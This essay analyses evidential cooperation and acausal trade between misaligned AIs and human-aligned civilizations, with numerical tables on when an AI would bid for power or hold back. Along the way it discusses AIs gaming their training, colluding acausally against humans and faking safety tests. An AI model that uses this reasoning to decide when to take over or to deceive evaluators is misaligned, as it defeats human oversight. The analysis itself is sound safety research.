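It isn't clear that r is above zero. Redwood Research thinks that models without superhuman abilities can't cooperate with mature alien civilizations in this way, because the two face such different decisions. An AI in training differs about as much from a mature human-aligned civilization deciding how to use galaxies. The AI's restraint could more easily be evidence about people who are still deciding how to build AI and whether to commit their successors to sharing.

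The AI also can't assume that it alone will bid while similar AIs hold back. Redwood Research suggests that breaking promises would "decorrelate" a civilization from those that keep theirs. The reader quoted earlier objects that it is unclear how anybody could decorrelate themselves this way. If you break a promise, you learn that civilizations like yours tend to break promises. Similarly, an AI that bids should expect that more of the AIs whose decisions resemble its own are bidding too.

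### Whether restraint is the cooperative act

All this assumes that the AI's counterpart to a human gift is to refrain from taking power. But the AI could also take power and then give human-like values a share of what it gains. This is closer to what the literature on ECL describes. Finnveden's suggestion that ECL might lead an AI to leave humanity a solar system concerns an AI that has already taken power.

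The next table compares three arrangements in a case where a bid for power has a one-in-ten chance of success and involves a loss of 0.02, on a scale where control of everything is worth 1 to each side. The value to each side grows with the square root of the share it controls.

| Arrangement | Value to the AI | Value to human-like values |
|---|---|---|
| The AI bids, and the winner keeps everything | 0.08 | 0.90 |
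| The AI bids and would give a tenth if it won, while humans would give 1% | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| The AI doesn't bid, and humans give 3% | 0.17 | 0.98 |

Both sides do better if they share after a bid than if they don't, but they do better still if the AI doesn't bid and humans give it a slightly larger share. This avoids the losses from a bid, and if values have diminishing returns, both sides also prefer a guaranteed division to a gamble for nearly everything. If values are linear, avoiding the losses is the only benefit. In that case, if humans give 9% to an AI that doesn't bid, the AI gets 0.09 and human-like values get 0.91, each 0.01 more than if they fight.

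This makes restraint better for the two sides combined, but it doesn't mean that ECL will bring it about. If humans will give the 3% anyway, the AI gets about 0.24 by bidding and only 0.17 by holding back. Cooperation then depends on the evidential link between the two sides' choices, and restraint requires a strong one. With no human gift, an AI that holds back gives up 0.08 to benefit human-like values by 0.1, a ratio of 1.25 units gained per unit lost. For an AI that wins and then gives away 1%, the ratio is about 20. If influence across groups is a tenth of influence within them, the two sides' ratios must multiply to more than 100 for cooperation to benefit both. If human-aligned civilizations also give away 1% at a ratio of 20, the product is 400 with an AI that shares but only 25 with one that holds back, so an AI in this position would bid for power and give away a little if it won.

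ECL could still discourage bids that were hardly worth making. Human-like values gain p from the AI's restraint, while the AI loses only p − k, so the ratio of their gain to its loss grows as p falls towards k. In the same example, this ratio has to exceed 5 for ECL to favour restraint, which it does when p is below 0.025. The AI would therefore bid only if its chance of success were above 2.5%, rather than above 2% as it would without ECL.

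The effect is larger if the fight is destructive. Forethought's *Project Ideas* describes a possible stage at which misaligned AIs have escaped human control and have a credible chance of taking over, but humans can still fight back. A cooperative solution could then leave both sides better off than conflict. If any bid destroys a quarter of the value the winner would have had, human-like values gain 0.325 from the AI's restraint and the AI loses 0.055. Human-like values therefore gain nearly 6 units for every unit the AI loses, which is enough for the exchange to pass the threshold.

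Finnveden makes a similar argument about human factions. A supporter of faction A can spend her effort competing with faction B for influence or working on something both factions value, such as reducing the risk of extinction. If she chooses the shared goal, A loses a little influence on her planet. But her choice is evidence that B's supporters elsewhere, who face the same choice about competing with A, also choose the shared goal. A then gains influence in those places, and everyone benefits from the extra shared work.

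An AI that wants crystals and whose builders have human-like values has a counterpart with human-like values whose builders want crystals. If neither AI bids for power, crystals lose 0.08 in the first civilization and gain 0.1 in the second, where the human-like AI would otherwise have had a one-in-ten chance of taking over. The two AIs' decisions may correlate unusually well because both are in training and controlled by builders who want something else. If the two kinds of AI are equally common, the exchange is worthwhile for the first AI when its influence over the second kind is more than 0.8 times its influence over its own kind.

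The two cases are unlikely to be equally common. Evolution presumably produces few species that want crystals everywhere. If the reverse case is a tenth as common, holding back gains at most 0.01 for crystals for every 0.08 it loses. An AI that wanted something many evolved species also want would have more counterparts, but it would have less reason to bid for power against builders who might share its goal.

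The way human-aligned civilizations would divide their gift creates a further problem. Suppose a thousand AIs want crystals, a thousand want spirals, and a tenth of all bids succeed. If they all bid, a hundred of each kind end up in power, and a human-aligned civilization that divides its gift according to how many AIs in power hold each goal gives equal amounts to both. If the crystal AIs all hold back, they lose the hundred civilizations they would have controlled, and the whole gift goes to spirals because no AI in power wants crystals.

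Human-aligned civilizations could avoid this by counting an AI that might have bid for power and didn't as having contributed something. In expectation, such an AI leaves human-like values a tenth of a civilization that they would otherwise have lost. If those values are linear in resources, this is worth as much to them as an AI in power handing over a tenth of its resources. Restraint could then be a cooperative act that others have reason to return, but an AI would have to expect human-aligned civilizations to count it as one.

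### When AIs correlate mainly with one another

An AI's decision may be better evidence of what other AIs decide than of what humans decide, since other AIs have minds and choices more like its own. That favours trade between early AIs with different goals, which Redwood Research mentions.

Cooperation of this kind could make a bid more attractive. Carlsmith reports Katja Grace's suggestion that the goals of an AI that games its training might drift. Once the AI performs well for strategic reasons, what it ultimately wants no longer affects its performance, so training could turn a paperclip maximizer into a staple maximizer without reducing its reward. A paperclip maximizer that knew this would see little point in gaming its training. The staple maximizer it might become is in the same position, so it seems that either both should game their training or neither should. Carlsmith guesses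 that neither would, unless they manage some elaborate form of cooperation.

ECL might lead whichever AI wins to share its resources among the 20 goals. If it shared them equally, and returns are square-root, a victory by a drifted successor would be worth about 0.22 to each goal, compared with 0.05 if the winner used everything for one goal picked at random. If h is 0.05, sharing raises the expected gain from a bid with a one-in-ten chance of success from zero to about 0.017. An AI may well lose less than that by gaming its training. So the reasoning that might lead an AI to spare something for human-like values could also give many AIs a common interest in defeating humans.

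Even an AI that expects to keep its own goal has to consider what happens when its rivals hold back. Suppose an AI in power would keep 81% of its resources and give 1% to each of the 19 other goals, while human-aligned civilizations would give each of the 20 goals only 0.2%. With linear values, the AI then prefers a rival's victory to a human one. When an AI with the same goal holds back, that goal loses 0.1 × (0.81 − 0.002) − 0.02, or about 0.061. When a rival holds back, the goal loses only 0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0008, but there are 19 rivals for every AI that shares the goal. If the AI's influence over rivals is as strong as over its own kind, their restraint adds a loss of about 0.015, which raises the total loss by a quarter. If instead human-aligned civilizations gave each goal 1% and AIs in power gave each of the other goals 0.2%, the 0.015 would be a gain and would offset about a fifth of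 what the AI loses through its own kind.

Human-aligned civilizations therefore compete with rival AIs to be the AI's partners. Redwood Research compares the situation to a game of coalitions, in which an early AI can side with humans or with a later AI. Humans have an advantage because they already exist and can make an explicit agreement, whereas the early AI would have to coordinate with the later one secretly or acausally. Redwood Research disagrees with people who think an AI that is very good at colluding with copies of itself would also be good at acausal cooperation with later AIs. In its view, acausal cooperation requires several difficult things besides settling on the same arbitrary signal.

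### AIs that the argument cannot reach

ECL gives an AI no direct reason to cooperate if the AI cares only about the near future. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but couldn't escape or take over for at least a year. It has no reason to care how anyone uses galaxies in the distant future, but it also has no reason to plan a takeover. AIs with short-term goals are therefore less dangerous, although one that could seize power within its time horizon might still try.

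An AI with local goals can be more dangerous if those goals extend far into the future. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* gives the example of an AI that wants its original data centre to keep recording high rewards undisturbed forever. It might want power to protect the data centre, and nothing that happens in a distant civilization would make up for losing it. But its developers could promise to look after the data centre if the AI doesn't bid for power. They would be the right people to offer this because nobody else could easily provide what the AI wants.

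A gift can still benefit an AI with local goals. For example, an AI that wants crystals only within its own galaxy would benefit if humans there made crystals to cooperate with AIs that want them everywhere. That gift would raise h for the local AI, even though the AI's own choices would give human-aligned civilizations no ECL reason to make the gift.

Much the same is true of an AI with universe-wide values that rejects evidential reasoning. It ignores whatever its restraint might indicate about distant humans or other AIs. But it still counts the resources that humans are going to devote to its values, which it would lose if its bid succeeded and keep if it failed, so it simply tests whether p(1 − h) exceeds k. If its bid succeeded, it would have no ECL reason to share. It responds to rewards that depend on its conduct, provided it believes the humans who offer them.

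## What human-aligned civilizations would have reason to do, before and after AI is built

People also face decisions about AI values, both before and after they build AI. A civilization that securely controls its AIs can consult advisers who know far more than anyone does now when it decides how to use its galaxies. People today control no galaxies, know almost nothing about distant minds, and may still lose control of the AIs they build.

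### Giving a share once control is secure

A civilization that wanted to serve AI values would first have to estimate what the AIs in power elsewhere want. The AIs it defeated are a biased sample, so it could also run many plausible training processes, including ones that aliens might use, and record which goals the resulting minds have and how often each kind wins a simulated contest for power. It would then want to know which of those minds cooperate for ECL's reasons. Testing this directly would use up some of the civilization's influence, so it might rely on indirect signs, such as whether a mind has universe-wide values and takes non-causal evidence seriously.

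The civilization would then have to divide its gift among the AIs' goals. Suppose 30% of the cooperating AIs in power want crystals and 3% want spirals, both are equally easy to make, and the civilization weights each goal by how common it is. If returns are logarithmic, the civilization maximizes the weighted total by giving crystals ten times as much as spirals. With square-root returns, the best division is proportional to the squares of the weights, so crystals get a hundred times as much. With linear returns, crystals get everything.

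Rare goals receive very little under this rule. If another 30% of the AIs are split evenly among a thousand goals, then with square-root returns the civilization would give all thousand goals together about a thousandth of what it gives to crystals. AIs with those goals would have little reason to take part. To give them more reason, the civilization could divide its gift more evenly or look for something that many of them want.

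Chi and Aldred tentatively suggest a policy of benefiting other cooperators' values whenever we can do so more efficiently than we can benefit our own. That threshold is too low if correlation across values is weak. For example, with a correlation ratio of one tenth and two equally numerous groups, a civilization should look for ways to help AI values that gain them more than ten times what its own values lose.

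Some of the best opportunities may come from using the same matter to serve two values. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) imagines that we want as many duck-like things as possible but don't know whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. We could value both meanings rather than pick one at random, since some structures might satisfy both. Similarly, a civilization might be able to build the computers that run its happy minds out of crystal. If this made them 2% less efficient but gave the crystal AIs 90% of what they could get from the whole civilization, AI values would gain 45 units for every unit that human-like values lost. This would work even if both sides had linear values, which otherwise leave little room for trade.

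The civilization should refuse to serve goals that are harmful by its own values, meaning goals that would make a galaxy worse than an empty one. A galaxy of crystals is about as good as an empty galaxy, so making one only uses up resources. Suppose a galaxy of happy minds is worth 1, an empty galaxy 0, and a galaxy of minds in pain −5. Replacing happy minds with minds in pain then loses 6 units, while replacing them with crystals loses about 1, so the AI's gain would have to be six times as large to make the exchange equally attractive. Goals that might involve suffering would be harder to judge, such as an AI's wish for vast computations whose inner workings nobody understands. The civilization could offer a version that it knew to be harmless, if the AIs would value that too.

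### What can wait and what can't

Finnveden is inclined to leave decisions about what humanity should eventually do to later, better-informed people, and to ask only what is urgent now. He thinks that if we take ECL seriously, it is very important that humanity eventually understands it deeply. The obvious way to help is to make a healthy and philosophically competent civilization more likely, but that was already important regardless of ECL.

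A civilization would also lose very little by waiting. Matolcsi estimates that each year of delay loses at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. At that rate, a thousand years of reflection would lose at most a hundred-thousandth.

But later people can't correct every mistake made now. Finnveden worries in particular that people might make unwise commitments if they believe they are in a commitment race, where each side tries to bind itself to a demand before the other does. Suppose two distant civilizations can each commit to accepting no less than 70% of the gains from an exchange. If only one commits, it gets 70% and the other gets 30%. If neither commits, they get half each, and if both commit, the exchange fails and they get nothing. A civilization that thinks the other has a 20% chance of committing, whatever it does, expects an average of 56% of the gains if it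 commits and 46% if it doesn't.

Correlation can reverse this. If the other civilization has a 50% chance of committing when this one commits and a 10% chance when it doesn't, committing brings 35% and holding back brings 48%. Finnveden suggests that ECL could discourage premature commitments, since they are an uncooperative gamble that risks leaving everybody worse off, and he counts this as a possible reason to spread knowledge of ECL. Generous commitments can also be premature. If people today bound their descendants to spend a tenth of all galaxies on paperclips, they would be relying on a stock example of what AIs might want.

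People might also learn too much too early. Finnveden says that we have no formal decision theory that is immune to harm from new information, and evidential reasoners who learn something out of curiosity could lose a reason to cooperate. According to Forethought's list of projects on backup plans, if AIs began to improve AI very quickly, our knowledge of distant civilizations could expand quickly too. It would be wise to decide beforehand which information we should welcome at once and which calls for precautions. For example, a government might settle its policy on sharing before it asked a superintelligent adviser how many civilizations share. Updateless choice is meant to avoid such problems, but according to the same list, existing versions of the theory are far from solving them.

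Finnveden suggests that it might be good to stop early AI systems from thinking about these topics until they and we are more competent. But an AI that knew nothing about ECL might make an irreversible choice without noticing what it gave up. For example, it might replace itself with a successor before considering whose choices correlate with its own. Finnveden's argument about successors implies that a hasty handover could lock in the wrong set of partners. Developers who keep an early AI away from these topics therefore also have reason to keep it from rewriting its own decision procedure.

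Some exchanges may also depend on acting before the outcome is known. People could resolve now that, if they keep control of AI, they will give something to the values of civilizations that lost it, in the hope that others in their position resolve the same. It isn't clear whether they have to do this in advance, since a later civilization that chose updatelessly would give without a pledge. One that didn't choose that way might give only because of a pledge. A written statement of intent that later people could revise would preserve some of their motive to give without binding them to our mistakes.

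### Whether ECL makes an AI takeover less bad

If an AI on Earth took over and filled its galaxies with crystals, distant AIs that want crystals would benefit. Finnveden thinks this could make a takeover slightly less bad for someone who accepts ECL with AIs, but is unlikely to reduce the usefulness of work on preventing misalignment by more than half.

His main reason is that he expects ECL to give AI values at most half the weight of our own. The case for empowering the AI is even weaker if it lacks universe-wide values or sympathy for ECL. Suppose a galaxy run by an AI is worth half as much to us as one we run, provided that cooperating AIs share the AI's goal. Even if every possible AI had such a goal, a takeover would lose half the value of the future. If the galaxy is worth only a tenth as much and three in ten AIs have such goals, the expected loss is 97%.

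Finnveden adds that ECL also lowers the value of preventing human extinction from other causes, such as pandemics, which is the most obvious alternative for people concerned with the long-term future. If humans died out, aliens would settle some of the space that humans would have used, and ECL gives us some reason to care about what those aliens want. He once estimated that aliens would never reach about a third of the space we could get to first. If there is also a one-in-three chance that intelligence would not evolve again on Earth, we should expect about a tenth of that space to stay empty. So even for someone with linear values who cared as much about alien values as about her own, ECL would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten. Finnveden expects the actual reduction to be less than half, because he doubts that alien values deserve more than half the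 weight of ours. Since ECL lowers the value of both priorities a little, it changes their relative value less than it changes the value of either one.

A takeover is also a very inefficient way to benefit AI values. With square-root returns, giving them 1% of resources already achieves 10% of what full control would. A takeover would add the other 90%, but human-like values would lose nearly everything. Someone who cares about crystals because of ECL therefore still has good reason to prevent the takeover and make crystals afterwards.

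In an online discussion of whether a future under misaligned AI would be nearly worthless, one participant guessed that perhaps half the value of such a future would come from acausal trade and half from the AI's own values. This need not conflict with Finnveden's estimate, because the total is small. Leaving trade aside, the participant valued a future under the AI's goals at about a ninth of one run on their own ideals, and seemed to value a future under human control at about two thirds. If trade doubled the value of the AI's future and added nothing to the human one, the AI's future would be worth two ninths, or a third as much as the human one. A takeover would then lose two thirds of the value of human control, and more if humans could trade too.

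The estimate also covers all acausal trade. Distant civilizations that want good things could get the AI to provide some of them in return for something it wants. That would make the takeover directly less bad by human values, whereas in Finnveden's argument it is less bad because the AI serves its own values, which ECL gives us a reason to care about.

Another participant objected that both halves of the estimate could be negative, and thought the expected value of a universe controlled by misaligned AI was probably negative. One reason was the risk of suffering. If very bad outcomes can be much worse than very good ones are good, even a small chance of them matters a lot. For example, if an AI-run future has a 90% chance of being worth 0.2 and a 10% chance of being worth −2, its expected value is −0.02, slightly worse than an empty universe. The objector also feared that a misaligned AI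 would compete with better civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, which could do more harm than its trades did good. The participant who made the estimate replied that distant civilizations would probably extort no more than 5% of usable resources, while trade might add about 10% of the value of our universe, but was "wildly uncertain" about both figures. If the objector is right, taking distant civilizations into account strengthens the case for preventing AI takeover.

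### Shaping an AI that may turn out misaligned

Developers may be able to influence what an AI is like even if they fail to align it. A later civilization can't do this for them, because in the cases that matter, the AI will already be in charge. Finnveden therefore thinks we may soon have unique opportunities to benefit or harm the values of misaligned AIs.

*ECL with AI*, a post summarized in Forethought's list, proposes that ECL might give us reason to empower the values of distant AIs that are sympathetic to ECL. If so, we might have reason to give our own AIs similar values, or to make them better at achieving what those distant AIs want. An AI that would have been misaligned anyway would then at least fill its galaxies with something that cooperators elsewhere value. Our choice to build it that way might be evidence that AIs building their own successors similarly lean towards human-like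 values.

Another approach is to make the AI a better partner for others, whatever it wants. Besides EDT and diminishing returns, Forethought's list includes the absence of spite, meaning the AI doesn't value frustrating what others want. This approach would benefit distant civilizations generally, including evolved ones, and Finnveden guesses that ECL makes such benefits 1.5 to 10 times as important. He also suggests preventing an AI from making bad decisions early on, such as rash commitments, since we can more easily affect what it does soon after we build it than a million years later.

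*AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* likewise mentions acausal reasons to make an AI from Earth "a nice acausal citizen", and argues that some morally desirable traits might be about as easy to train as obedience. One possible reason, from Forethought's list, is that willingness to accept correction may be an unnatural trait that training rarely produces, while the absence of spite may be common under some kinds of training. Spite might be more likely, for example, in an AI trained only on zero-sum games.

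Researchers could test this by training models under different conditions and comparing their dispositions. But the trait has to survive after humans lose control of the AI, and nobody can reproduce those situations beforehand. Training a finished model to answer test questions kindly might change it only superficially. As a last resort, developers could train several models in different ways and deploy the one that tested best, though the models might guess what the tests were for and fake the results. Forethought's list emphasizes that all these schemes would be much worse than building an aligned AI.

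### Bostrom's porous values

Bostrom proposed a more specific way to make an AI easy to trade with, which is to give it a "porous" value. A value is porous if it concerns a very large region but takes hardly any resources to satisfy in each part of it, which leaves room for other values. His example is an AI that wants other superintelligences to each build a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file. The AI can't build the cookies for them, but each of them can build one using almost no resources. In return, the AI lets them influence how it uses its galaxies.

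Bostrom presents this as a fallback for developers who can't specify human values in time. Their attempt might produce an AI that wants only paperclips it has made itself. Such an AI might have no interest in acausal trade, but adding a porous value would give it one. Its trading partners would know nothing about the people on Earth and so couldn't help them directly, but if some partners cared about the species that build AIs, they could use their influence to have the AI help. Bostrom also thinks that giving other civilizations' AIs some influence over ours might be a decent thing to do, and that it might make those civilizations more likely to do the same, which is close to the reasoning behind ECL.

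His formula for combining the two goals, apart from a tiny extra term, is

U = U<sub>1</sub> × (1 + γU<sub>2</sub>).

U<sub>1</sub> is the AI's main goal, here the number of paperclips. U<sub>2</sub> is the fraction of independently created alien AIs that build a cookie, and γ sets how much weight U<sub>2</sub> gets. With γ at 0.1, getting 1% of those AIs to build cookies multiplies U by 1.001, so an AI with 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies should be willing to give up about 10<sup>8</sup> of them. Bostrom gives 10<sup>9</sup>, which seems ten times too high for his formula. He then supposes that the aliens capture only 1% of the gains, that only 1% of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values carry only 1% of the weight within that group. This leaves a thousand galaxies for human benefit on his figure and a hundred on the corrected one. Either would be far better than none for anyone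 whose values are easy to satisfy, but almost negligible for a total utilitarian.

The cookie must be easy for today's developers to specify, hard for other young civilizations to make by accident, and easy enough for a superintelligence to guess. The guess needn't be exact, since a superintelligence could try a septillion different files. Bostrom considers using the human genome as the cookie, to attract AIs that come from species like ours, but finds that this would fail in a small universe because nobody else has our genome. In a large universe, so many species would choose their own genomes that almost any plausible genome would be somebody's cookie, and AIs of every origin could join in.

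The value also has to avoid bad incentives. Suppose it depended on the fraction of all regions the size of the observable universe that contain a cookie. If superintelligence were extremely rare, no amount of trade would noticeably change that fraction, so our AI would ignore trade. If the value depended instead on the fraction of all superintelligences that build cookies, an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself, and AIs competing this way might waste as much as they stood to gain. Counting only independently created AIs removes the incentive to make copies but leaves an incentive to prevent rivals from arising.

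Finally, if many AIs want the same cookie, ours could rely on the others to offer something in return for it. Bostrom's remedy is to count only cookies that somebody built because our AI wanted them. This requires a precise account of what would have happened if our AI had wanted something else, which is hard to give. His scheme also assumes that developers can write down what an AI wants. Developers who train language models can't do this, so they would have to hope that training produced a similar goal.

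### Why it is hard to tell whether shaping would help

Finnveden calls this topic "very gnarly" and says it is hard to tell which changes would be good or bad. Suppose that an AI, if misaligned, would want only to keep a reward counter running in its own data centre, and so would have no ECL reason to share anything. Developers believe that many AIs in power want crystals everywhere, so they find a way to make this AI want them as well as the counter. The table gives invented figures for the effect, with the value of human control set at 1.

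| What the developers do | Chance of takeover | Value of a takeover | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Add the crystal goal, with no effect on the risk | 20% | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Add the crystal goal, which raises the risk slightly | 23% | 0.2 | 0.816 |

The change doubles the value of a takeover in this example, because the AI now trades with distant civilizations and makes something that cooperators want. But an AI that wants crystals everywhere has a use for galaxies, so it has more reason to take over than one that only cares about what happens in its data centre. If the chance of takeover rises by more than 2.5 percentage points, the change does more harm than good.

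Adding the crystal goal can do harm even if the risk of takeover stays the same. Without it, the AI might have guarded its data centre and left most galaxies to aliens, some of whom partly share our values. If that made its takeover worth 0.25, adding the goal would lower the expected value from 0.85 to 0.84. The developers could also be wrong about what the AIs correlated with them want. If those AIs prefer spirals, the crystals benefit nobody whose choices are correlated with the developers' choices.

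Giving an AI diminishing returns looks safer, because it could make the AI easier to trade with and less inclined to gamble on a takeover. In an interview with Wiblin, William MacAskill argues that training AIs to be averse to risk could greatly reduce the danger, since a misaligned AI that preferred a modest guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world would make a deal. An AI whose returns diminish with the resources it controls would behave as MacAskill hopes. But if an AI's returns diminish only with the total number of crystals in the universe, and it believes that distant AIs have already made an enormous number, then whatever it adds is tiny compared with the total. Each galaxy is worth almost exactly as much to it as the last, so it would gamble on a takeover as readily as an AI with linear values. Developers who tested both AIs with small sums of money might see no difference.
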